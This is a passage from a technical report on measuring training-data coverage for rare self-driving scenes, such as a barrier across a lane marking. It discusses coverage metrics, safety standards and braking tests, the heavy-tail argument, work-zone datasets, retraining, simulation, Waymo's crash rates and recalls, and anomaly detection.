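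No attribute in the trial describes a barrier, so full pair coverage says nothing about one. Adding "barrier present" and "lane marking present" to the list would not be enough. A dataset can contain all four combinations of their values in ordinary scenes:

| | Lane marking present | No lane marking |
|---|---|---|
| **Barrier present** | A barrier stands on the shoulder of a marked motorway | A barrier stands beside an unmarked side road |
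| **No barrier** | The motorway is open | The side road is open |

Pair coverage is 100% even though no barrier in the data crosses a marking. Raising $k$ doesn't help, because the list records which objects are present but not how they relate to each other.

The developer can solve this problem by adding an attribute, "position of barrier relative to the followed line", with the values "absent", "beside" and "across". The empty cell then becomes obvious. But someone has to think of the relation first, and including all relations again produces a huge number of combinations. With 20 kinds of object and five spatial relations, there are 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 yes-or-no attributes, which form more than seven million pairs of values. Attribute coverage therefore works well for checking gaps that a developer already suspects but poorly for finding new ones.

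### Neuron coverage

Other measures avoid hand-written attributes by looking inside the network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, borrowed the idea from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test image raises its output above a threshold. If $a_j(x)$ is the output of neuron $j$ for image $x$, $t$ is the threshold and $N$ is the number of neurons, the *neuron coverage* of a test set $T$ is

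$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,j : \max_{x \in T} a_j(x) > t\,\}\right|}{N}.$$

A test set that activates 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons has 90% neuron coverage. Lowering the threshold at which a neuron counts as activated can raise this figure without any new images.

DeepXplore altered images to increase neuron coverage and to make similar networks disagree. It found many errors, including one in which a driving network steered into a guard rail when the image became slightly darker. The search for disagreements alone could have found these errors, so they are weak evidence that coverage was a useful guide.

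Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took existing methods for generating images that fool a network and added a reward for activating more varied neurons. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular output classes. The study is strong evidence against assuming that a higher coverage score means a better test set. However, its defects came from deliberately altered images, so it doesn't establish how coverage relates to failures on unusual but real road scenes.

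Cheng and colleagues give a reason to expect poor results, though they did not test it experimentally. A condition in an ordinary program usually represents a situation the programmer had in mind, but engineers cannot assign a meaning to a neuron and can only guess at its meaning after training. Activating every neuron therefore does not mean that every situation has been tested.

They also reject modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter code measure that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. A network with smooth neurons has no branches to test, so the requirement is trivial. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, every neuron acts as a branch, and there are too many combinations to test.

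Neuron coverage can miss an unseen combination of familiar features, such as a barrier across a lane marking. Images of roadside barriers can activate the neurons that respond to barriers, and images of open roads can activate those that respond to lines. If an image of the two together activates no additional neuron, adding it to the test set does not increase neuron coverage, even if the network fails on it.

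### Density in feature space

A network's later layers convert each image into a list of numbers, its *features*. These numbers act as coordinates, placing the image at a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where images that the network treats as similar lie close together. A developer can then measure coverage by checking whether new scenes have training examples nearby.

Let $f(x)$ be the features of an image, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the training images and $u_1, \dots, u_q$ a set of new images. For a chosen distance $r$, one simple measure is

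$$C_r = \frac{1}{q}\left|\{\,j : \min_i \lVert f(u_j) - f(x_i) \rVert \le r\,\}\right|.$$

If 940 of 1,000 frames from a new city have a training frame within distance $r$, coverage is 94%. The developer can inspect the other 60 and decide whether to label them. Because the developer doesn't have to name unusual attributes in advance, this method is better than attribute counts at finding unexpected gaps.

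This measure treats a region with one training image the same as a region with a thousand. *Density* distinguishes them by counting how many training images lie near a point or by measuring the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest one. A single frame of a barrier across a line would bring the nearest distance for a similar frame almost to zero, but the density around it would stay low. That fits the training problem better, since a network learns little from one frame in a million. (Software can also calculate density while the car is driving, to recognise unfamiliar scenes.)

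The weakness of this measure is that similarity depends on the network's own features. Many image classifiers average each feature over all positions in the picture before their last layer. This removes the information about where a barrier stands, so a barrier beside the line and one across it can produce nearly the same features. The scene with the barrier across the line would then appear to lie in a densely covered region for the same reason that the network might misjudge it.

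Irrelevant differences can also dominate the distance. For example, an empty road at dusk may be further from the training images than a blocked road at noon. A developer can reduce both problems by taking features from a network trained on a different task, but then has to show that those features preserve the relations that matter for driving. The radius $r$ also has no natural value, and a large enough $r$ makes every dataset look complete.

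Measuring feature-space coverage also requires a representative set of new images. If the 1,000 frames come from cars that avoid roadworks, the score will not drop even when the training data contains no barriers.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A statistical method can estimate how often situations outside a dataset will occur, even though nobody has listed them. Alan Turing devised it for wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The quantity of interest is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

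$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual encounters and engineers sort them into kinds, such as "mattress on the motorway" or "horse in a bus lane". If 600 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 600 / 10,000, or 6%, so about one in 17 further unusual encounters should be of a new kind.

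This works because each encounter can be removed from the records and treated as a new one. Its kind is missing from the remaining 9,999 only if it was the single example of that kind. Repeating this for every encounter gives 600 new ones out of 10,000. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after 9,999 encounters, but on average the estimate exceeds the missing mass after 10,000 by at most 0.01 percentage points.

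The estimate is also fairly precise at this sample size. If another 250 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.4% to 6.6% for the missing mass.

These figures assume that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same distribution as past ones. Fleet data often breaks the first assumption, because several cars pass the same roadworks on the same day. A type of closure that occurred at only one site may then have, for example, five records, so it no longer counts as seen once and the estimate is too low. Expansion to a new city breaks the second assumption, and the size of the change cannot be calculated from the old records.

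The engineers must also sort encounters consistently, because the sorting changes the estimate. It falls to zero if they merge the 600 single cases into broader kinds that have other examples, and rises to 100% if they treat every encounter as unique. If they sort by object, a barrier across a lane marking no longer adds to the estimate, because it is grouped with thousands of other encounters under "barrier".

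A fleet may not record every unusual encounter, although measures of coverage tacitly assume that it does. Cars typically save data when a driver intervenes, the software's confidence is low or a collision occurs. If a car follows a line past the edge of a barrier while the software's confidence is high, and there is no intervention or collision, the car may save no data.

The 6% is a share of unusual encounters, not of all driving, and it doesn't measure danger. It could consist of 600 kinds of encounter that each account for 0.01%, or 60,000 kinds at 0.0001% each, which would be much harder to fix by collecting examples. Still, this is the only measure here that estimates the probability of meeting a kind that is missing from the data, and a developer with good records can calculate it in minutes.

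### Coverage in safety standards

Standards mostly supply the lists against which developers measure coverage. BSI's PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) give taxonomies that divide an operational design domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as traffic. A developer marks which entries the system is meant to handle and can then count the test scenes for each.

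PAS 1883 lists lane markings under the drivable area and roadworks under temporary road structures. A test programme could therefore cover both entries with separate scenes and still include no barrier across a lane marking, the same gap as in the table of pairs. This is more a limit on using the taxonomy as a checklist than a fault in the taxonomy, which is meant to state where a system may operate. A test specification must also describe where the objects stand and how they move.

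ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a technical fault, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The table gives a version of the barrier scene for each of the four combinations.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers know that barriers can cross the line, and the car hits them | Engineers know about the scene, and the car changes lanes |
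| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered the scene, and the car would hit the barrier | Nobody has considered the scene, but the car would stop because its lidar detects any solid object |

Developers are supposed to shrink the areas of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can deal with a known hazard by improving the system or restricting where it operates. For unknown hazards, they first have to find the scenarios through analysis, road driving or a search in simulation.

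The grid does not include a coverage percentage because nobody can count the unknown scenarios. A Good-Turing estimate can give the approximate total probability of unknown scenarios if its assumptions hold, but it cannot show how much of that probability comes from hazardous ones.

A scenario's place in the grid also depends on how broadly engineers describe it. After the events of April and May 2026, Waymo knew that the scenario "closed freeway lane" was hazardous, and its June software update was meant to make that scenario safe. When three cars entered the closure near Burlingame in November, either the known scenario was still hazardous or this closure differed in a way nobody had recognised.

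### Obstacles in official tests

Official tests cover far fewer situations, and US tests do not require a barrier across the lane as an obstacle. The NTSB raised this problem after the Mountain View crash. It reasoned that emergency braking should protect people when the driver or the automation makes a mistake, so at high speed it has to respond to roadside hardware as well as vehicles.

In the resulting recommendation, H-20-1, the NTSB asked NHTSA to broaden the braking tests in the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers. The tests would include "common obstacles, such as traffic safety hardware, cross-traffic vehicle profiles" and other objects found on highways. The NTSB also repeated an older recommendation, H-15-4, for tests at higher speeds.

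Both appear in an undated list of open NTSB recommendations that NHTSA publishes. The NTSB again asked for more robust collision-avoidance tests in NCAP in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). In an April letter to NHTSA about two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, the NTSB (2026) replaced two driver-monitoring recommendations from the Mountain View report but did not mention H-20-1. NHTSA's list still shows the two replaced recommendations as open, so it may be out of date.

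The next version of NHTSA's NCAP adds pedestrian emergency braking, lane-keeping assist, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention, according to CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5 star safety ratings new crash prevention rules until 2027*. NHTSA postponed these additions from the 2026 model year to 2027. A lane-keeping test measures whether a car stays within the lane markings, so a car that follows a line into a barrier could do well on it.

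NCAP only rates cars, but a separate federal safety standard, FMVSS 127, requires all new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking for both vehicles and pedestrians (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Jacob (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the tests with a vehicle ahead go up to about 62 mph (100 km/h).

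The standard fills an important gap for vehicles. In the 2024 BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph hit a stationary car in a work zone at night. The NTSB found that the Ford's recorded data first showed the car as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. Stopped cars, motorway speeds and darkness are each common, but the NTSB concluded that the combination was probably more than the Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle. It noted that the new standard addresses such scenarios.

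Of five obstacle types (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, construction barriers and crash attenuators), the US standard covers two. Cars don't necessarily pass the tests for those two. Jacob reports that in NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA therefore proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Safety advocates called this an unnecessary delay, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

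Adding barriers to the tests would require some care, because braking for the wrong object is also dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports truck drivers' complaints that emergency braking had reacted to overpass shadows and to guard rails on curves. A fair test would need one run in which a barrier blocks the lane and the car must brake, and another in which the same barrier stands beside a curving lane and the car must not brake. FMVSS 127 already includes tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks.

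In Europe, the independent rating programme Euro NCAP tests some situations that the older US tests left out. Its October 2025 protocol for driver assistance, as the NTSB describes it, includes *cut-out* scenarios, in which the car ahead moves away and reveals a second car. The test car is then two or three seconds from hitting the second car, or about 56 to 83 metres away at 100 km/h. The hidden obstacle is again a vehicle, so these scenarios resemble the fire-truck crash in Culver City more closely than the closed lane near Dallas.

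## Whether more data closes the gaps

Because official tests don't require a car to stop for a barrier across its lane, developers have to decide for themselves how to prepare for one. The usual approach is to collect examples and retrain the network. The argument that enough data will eventually suffice has four premises:

- Rare kinds of situation recur, so a large fleet will meet each of them.
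- The cars record these encounters, and engineers can find them in the recordings.
- The network learns to handle a kind of situation from the few examples that engineers find.
- Retraining on those examples does not make the network worse at everything else.

If any of these fails for barriers across lane markings, more driving will not close that gap.

### The case for more data

Fleets now drive far enough to make the argument plausible. In 2015, Waymo's cars drove 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week on real roads, according to Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road* (2015). By spring 2026, they were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to the electric-vehicle news site EVwire. At that rate, the fleet would meet a barrier layout that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet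 it about once in 830 years. Engineers can also use a software update to apply what they learn from one car to the whole fleet.

Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that end-to-end models help a car get through scenes it has never seen. Nebot and Berrio Perez made a similar claim about construction zones. If they are right, a training set needs enough barriers, in enough positions, for the network to learn not to drive into them, rather than every scene a car might meet.

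Koopman thinks there are too many edge cases to catch them all, because ordinary things combine in countless ways and the right response often depends on local custom. His examples include chairs that people leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, and students who run across a busy road just before classes start. He adds that developers only need to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he thinks that is at least a decade away, if it can be done at all.

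### How many kinds of surprise there are

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Each kind would appear about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck engineers would fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal about 1% of them, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

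More generally, suppose there are $K$ kinds, each occurring at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and engineers fix each kind perfectly after it first appears. The probability that a given kind has not appeared after $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$, so the expected number of surprises per mile is

$$s(m) = K \lambda \, e^{-\lambda m}.$$

If there are 100,000 kinds of corner case and each occurs once in a billion miles, a surprise comes every 10,000 miles at first. After 100 million miles, engineers have fixed about 9,500 kinds, but about 90% are unseen and a surprise still comes every 11,050 miles. The table compares this with shorter and longer tails that also start with a surprise every 10,000 miles.

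| Number of kinds | Each occurs once in | Still unseen after 100 million miles | Miles between surprises after 100 million miles | Miles between surprises after 1 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | 0.005% | 220 million | Practically no surprises left |
| 10,000 | 100 million miles | 37% | 27,200 | 220 million |
| 100,000 | 1 billion miles | 90% | 11,050 | 27,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion miles | 99% | 10,100 | 11,050 |

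Real roads probably produce both common and rare kinds of surprise, which can make early progress misleading. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 kinds that each occur once in a million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion. The first 10 million miles then raise the distance between surprises from 10,000 to about 20,200 miles, but the next 90 million raise it only to 22,100. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) describes this slowdown as a ceiling and warns that it could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

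Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to real roads, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A Good-Turing estimate doesn't settle this, because it gives the total probability of unseen kinds but not how many there are.

The best reply to Koopman is that one fix may cover many kinds of surprise. If learning one barrier layout also teaches the network 99 similar ones, 100,000 kinds behave like 1,000 families that each occur once in 10 million miles. The top row of the table then applies, and 100 million miles of data would remove almost every surprise. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, holds a version of this view. He told Tech Brew that trying to collect every case fails because there are too many rare ones, but that a system able to reason about how the world works would need much less data.

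The calculation also favors data collection by assuming that one appearance is enough for a perfect fix. If each fix needed ten recordings, engineers would have fixed almost none of the 100,000 kinds after 100 million miles. How many examples a fix needs and how many other scenes that fix covers therefore matter more than the length of the tail alone.

### What incident-free miles prove

A developer might argue that the shape of the tail doesn't matter if its cars have driven a long way without a serious crash. The *rule of three* gives the strength of that evidence. If crashes occur independently at a rate of $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-pn}$. This chance is 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so $n$ crash-free miles show with 95% confidence that

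$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred million crash-free miles rule out rates above about one crash in 33 million miles. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million takes 300 million crash-free miles, or 75 weeks at 4 million miles a week. One crash along the way raises the requirement to about 470 million miles. Koopman's rule in 2018 was to test for three to ten times the target distance between critical mishaps. For a target of 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, which he compared to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

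The bound applies only to the software that drove the miles and the roads it drove on. Strictly speaking, a software update or a move to a new city restarts the count, although much of the old evidence is probably still relevant.

A large mileage total can also include very few rare scenes. Suppose a barrier crosses the lane line a car is following once in 100,000 miles. Three million crash-free miles would include about 30 such barriers, and 30 successes would not rule out a system that hits one barrier in ten.

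### Finding rare scenes in recordings

Engineers have to find useful scenes in their recordings before they can train on them. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful. According to Tech Brew, Motional built a system called Omnitag that uses machine learning to search video, audio and lidar recordings, instead of having people search them.

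Many search tools use a vision-language model. CLIP, a widely used one, has one network $f$ for images and another $g$ for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To search, an engineer types a description $q$, and the software ranks every image $x$ by its similarity to that description:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, q) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(q)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(q) \rVert}.$$

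Hu and colleagues used CLIP to search the CODA dataset and found 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog, which they then checked by hand. This saves a lot of labelling, but an engineer still has to think of the description to search for. Success with fog is also weak evidence that the search would find a barrier across the line the car is following, because it would have to recognise a relation between two things in the image rather than a condition of the whole image.

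Results for work zones are less encouraging. In *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) searched two public driving datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary, for work zones. Detic, an open-vocabulary detector that relies on CLIP, found 32 images in BDD100K with a precision of 52.4%, so only about half of its finds were correct. A conventional detector trained on the researchers' own work-zone images found 411, with a precision of 84.9%. In Mapillary, Detic found 125 images and the conventional detector found 558. A developer may therefore need a good collection of work-zone images before it can efficiently find more.

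Both searches counted an image as a work zone only if it showed at least three work-zone objects of at least two types, covering at least 10% of the picture. A row of identical barriers across a lane would fail this rule because it contains only one type of object, and a work zone far ahead would usually be too small. The trained detector found work zones in 0.4% of BDD100K images and 2.3% of Mapillary images, but the true shares could be higher.

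### What networks learn from work-zone data

ROADWork's 7,416 images from 18 US cities show more than 5,000 work zones. About a third of the images come from the researchers' own drives in Pittsburgh, and the rest from an existing collection of road videos. Annotators outlined 15 types of object, including cones, barriers and arrow boards. They also tagged how the work changed the road, using labels such as "lane shift" or "fully blocked". One person wrote all the descriptions of where objects stood. The tags and descriptions capture some of the relations that a list of objects leaves out.

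Existing models did badly on these images. Ghosh and colleagues measured *average precision* (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. Neither Detic nor OpenSeeD, another open-vocabulary detector, scored above 4.2. Mask R-CNN, a conventional detector, scored about 30 after training on ROADWork. A few thousand relevant images thus helped much more than the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that those pairs contain little about work zones.

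However, the low scores partly reflect wrong labels, and a car can still avoid a barrier that its software has located but mislabeled as a fence. When the researchers used Detic to help outline objects, they kept many of its shapes but discarded its class labels because so many were wrong.

The trained detector scored 44 on large objects but only 16 on small ones, which include distant barriers. Pasting cut-out objects into other training images, an easy way to create more examples, raised the overall score by 0.5 points but lowered the score for small objects by 2.7. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather, so the results don't cover roadworks at night.

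Examples from one city helped only partly in others. Accuracy across all cities rose 7.4 points as the researchers added labelled images from more cities. A detector they adapted to new cities with unlabelled images scored 13.8 points lower on barricades and 20.7 points lower on vertical panels than one trained on labels from every city. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the world has more than 500 cities with at least a million inhabitants, too many to label one by one.

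Adapting the data to another country took moderate work. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, kept about 4,200 ROADWork images and relabelled them for German roads with only four object types. They trained a YOLO detector on these images, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 images from Berlin. At a high confidence threshold, the detector had 99% precision and 76% recall on barriers. Most of the missed objects were far away.

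Wullrich and colleagues do not report a detector trained on Berlin images alone, so the benefit of the US images is uncertain. The best evidence of a benefit is that the detector found traffic cones well even though the Berlin data had only 89 of them. This evidence is weak because the test set contained only ten cones.

Their most useful addition was images without roadworks. The researchers checked about 100,000 frames in which an early version had reported roadwork objects, and added the more than 3,200 problematic ones to the data. This raised the share of images without roadworks from 10% to over 60%. False detections fell by more than 80%, and missed objects by 25%. For the barrier scene, this suggests that a developer should also collect images of things that resemble barriers but do not block the lane.

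None of these detectors outputs where the closed part of the road begins. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, BF++, trained to do this. It takes a camera image, plus lidar data in one version, and draws separate curves for lane boundaries, work-zone boundaries and possible paths. When barriers cross a painted line, the lane and work-zone curves should cross too, so the software represents the conflict explicitly.

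Sahu and colleagues trained the network on simulated drives through two towns and tested it in four others. They counted a predicted curve as correct if it was on average within half a metre of the true one. For work-zone boundaries, the camera version's F1 score was 0.72 in the familiar towns and 0.17 in the unseen ones. For lane boundaries, it fell from 0.97 to 0.52. The simulated data for the familiar towns contained 137,749 frames, but many showed the same streets and layouts under different conditions, and the number of frames evidently did not make up for the lack of different places.

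Even so, the network drove fairly well in simulation. Over 211 closed-loop routes through work zones, the camera version had a driving score of 63.0 and 45 collisions, while SimLingo scored 59.3 and had 71 collisions. But SimLingo completed more routes successfully, 37.4% against 31.3%. BF++ had a separate rule that used lidar to slow or stop the car for obstacles, which may explain some of the difference in collisions.

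Another German dataset, RZDG, records the map positions of barriers and road beacons. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2025) used it in *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* to locate about 90% of the objects in real recordings to within a metre, but only 57% of their system's reports were correct. The table compares how well each dataset's labels capture a barrier across a lane marking. WorkZonePlan is the dataset behind BF++.

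| Dataset | Source of the scenes | Size | Do the labels show that a barrier crosses a lane marking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROADWork | 18 US cities | 7,416 images | Partly, through scene tags and descriptions |
| Berlin images of Wullrich and colleagues | Berlin | 2,000 images | No, they mark only objects |
| RZDG | Ingolstadt and the CARLA simulator | 1,357 real and 8,591 simulated frames | No, they place barriers but not lane markings |
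| WorkZonePlan | Real roads and the CARLA simulator | 5,178 real and 149,478 simulated frames | Yes, through separate curves for lanes and work zones |

### Retraining without forgetting

Retraining on new examples can overwrite what a network learned from old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes a selection of old examples into the new training data.

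Hu and colleagues' method, VLM-C4L, combines replay with a search for corner cases. They fine-tuned detectors already trained on Waymo images, using CODA's glare and fog images and a core set of 10,000 Waymo images. The table gives average precision before and after fine-tuning.

| Detector | Glare | Fog | Ordinary Waymo images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse R-CNN | 14.6 → 32.5 | 16.7 → 30.7 | 36.4 → 34.7 |
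| Cascade-DETR | 18.8 → 30.4 | 18.0 → 24.9 | 35.5 → 33.3 |

The gains in glare and fog are much larger than the losses on ordinary images, but ordinary scenes are much more common. If glare affected 1% of driving, a gain of 17.9 points there would add about 0.2 points to the overall average, while a loss of 1.7 points elsewhere would subtract about 1.7. Such an update makes sense only if mistakes in glare are much more dangerous than mistakes elsewhere, or if the developer can remove the loss.

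A larger core set reduces forgetting but limits how well the model learns new skills. With 20,000 core images instead of 3,000, Sparse R-CNN did better on Waymo scenes but worse on glare and fog.

After each round, VLM-C4L adds some of the new corner cases to the core set so that later training does not erase them. To choose them, it makes several altered copies of each image, for example with different brightness, and checks how often the network gives the same answer. If the most common answer appears in only five of ten copies, the uncertainty is $1 - 5/10 = 0.5$, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so the image goes into the core set. If the network labels a barrier as road in all ten copies, the uncertainty is zero and the image is left out, so the method can miss the confident mistakes that most need correcting.

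Most of the improvement came from altering the training images. Sparse R-CNN scored 20.4 when the glare images were split randomly into training and test sets. Using the vision-language model to balance the split raised the score to 23.9, while altering the training images with the random split raised it to 29.7. Changing the split also changes the test images, so the 3.5-point gain from balancing may partly reflect an easier test.

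These experiments cover only glare and fog, so they don't show that replay would work as well for an unseen arrangement of objects, such as a barrier across a lane marking.

Koopman doubts that retraining reliably fixes even a known problem. He cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end networks make unwanted behavior harder to remove, because engineers cannot easily tell which training examples would change it. The November entries near Burlingame came after Waymo's June update for construction zones, which is consistent with his view, but the company hasn't said publicly whether the update included retraining.

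### Simulated rare scenes

Developers can also create scenes that their cars have not encountered. In 2015, Waymo wrote that even more than a million miles of testing would not show every possible situation. It set up a team to invent strange situations, such as a person bursting out of a portable toilet at the roadside, and stage them on a test track. Engineers then used simulation to produce hundreds or thousands of versions of each scene, changing details such as the pedestrian's height or angle of approach.

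Simulation is an easy way to fill a known gap such as the barrier scene. An engineer can place barriers across a lane marking at many angles, in rain or at night, and the simulator supplies exact labels. However, Koopman points out that simulation and test tracks cover only situations someone has thought of.

Simulated roadworks can also be too orderly. Yan and colleagues arranged theirs according to German traffic regulations, and Sahu and colleagues based their layouts on official designs. Real crews sometimes leave a site less orderly, as near Dallas in 2017, where the old stripe still ran into the barrier. A simulator that always removes or covers the old paint would never produce that scene.

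Differences in appearance and sensor noise add to this *simulation-to-reality gap*. In WZPlanner, adding lidar lowered the F1 score for work-zone boundaries from 0.17 to 0.16 in unseen simulated towns, but raised it from 0.51 to 0.55 on real recordings after fine-tuning. A developer with only the simulated result might have decided that lidar was useless for this task. Hu and colleagues conclude that real-world data is ultimately essential.

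Newer simulators use a *world model*, a network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will record next, given the car's actions. In principle, an engineer could take a recording of an open motorway, add barriers across the left line, and let the driving software steer through the generated scene. This could narrow the gap in appearance because the images derive from real ones. Tech Brew reports that developers already use AI-based simulation to create scenes such as dangerous weather, and in January 2026 Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a suite of AI models, simulation tools and datasets for self-driving cars.

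However, a world model also has gaps in its training data. If its training recordings almost never showed a barrier across a lane line, it may draw the barrier badly or place it on the shoulder, where barriers usually stand. Koopman expects generated data to help with unusual combinations but not to be enough, because the generator is itself a statistical model.

### Waymo's crash rates and the flooded-road recall

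Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence that a driving system can be safe overall without training data that covers every situation. In September 2026, the company claimed 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The claimed reduction in serious crashes was 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

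An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found lower crash rates, though with older data. It covered crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

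The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These figures measure the whole system, so they can't show how much of the reduction came from training data. Lidar, cautious driving rules and the absence of drunk or tired drivers probably contributed too. Waymo also claimed an 82% reduction in injury crashes in its previous update, which covered 220 million miles. The percentage didn't visibly improve over the additional 51 million miles, though the fleet was expanding into new places at the same time.

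Meanwhile, the cars were making mistakes that few human drivers would make. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down but still drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, and was swept away (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over the problem in May, a month before its recall for freeway construction zones.

More pictures of floods might not have prevented the problem behind Waymo's recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". By that description, perception worked well enough to trigger a response, but the response was wrong. A lack of data could still be the cause if a network had learned the response from examples that included too few floods, but the filing's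 description doesn't show whether that happened. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, according to The Next Web (2026).

Self-driving cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail in new ways. Human crashes often result from speeding, alcohol or inattention, and a computer can avoid many of them but still mishandle a flood. If a new kind of failure caused one crash in every 10 million miles, Waymo's rate in the IIHS study would rise from 1.28 to 1.38 crashes per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink only from 68% to 66%. At 4 million miles a week, the failure would still cause about 20 crashes a year.

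Crash rates also leave out dangerous events that end without a crash. According to *Data*, a news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, NHTSA's incident data included no Waymo incidents there related to freeway construction, although Waymo's cars had entered closed construction zones in the city six times in April. Waymo also compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, so the comparison provides little information about its cars on freeways.

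Averages also hide how failures cluster. When one person drives into a closed lane, the next driver may notice the cones and stay out. Waymo's cars share software, so a scene that misleads one can mislead others. In the Bay Area in May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones on the same day.

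## Recognising an unfamiliar scene while driving

More training data will not cover every scene, so a car may also need to detect scenes unlike its training data while driving. Most methods for this compute an *anomaly score* for a whole image or for each pixel, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score may measure errors in predicting the next video frame, the network's uncertainty or the distance from training examples. The barrier across the lane line is hard to flag with any of these scores because only the arrangement is unfamiliar.

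### Errors in predicting the next frame

In 2019, Bolte and colleagues built a detector that predicts each video frame from the preceding ones and counts prediction errors only on people, vehicles and other mobile objects. They trained the prediction network on two of three demonstration videos from Cityscapes and tested it on the third. At first, the errors were large wherever the image contained fine detail, so the team blurred both the predicted and the real frame before comparing them.

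In one test video, the detector gave its highest score to a woman who suddenly crossed the street in a bend. It also gave fairly high scores to an oncoming car and a car turning right ahead. These scores are sensible, but they are only examples. No dataset of labelled corner cases existed at the time, so Bolte and colleagues could not measure how many corner cases the detector missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

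The detector also scales each score between the lowest and highest errors in a reference set of frames. If those frames come from the current drive, even an uneventful trip contains a frame with the maximum score. A fixed set of validation frames avoids this problem.

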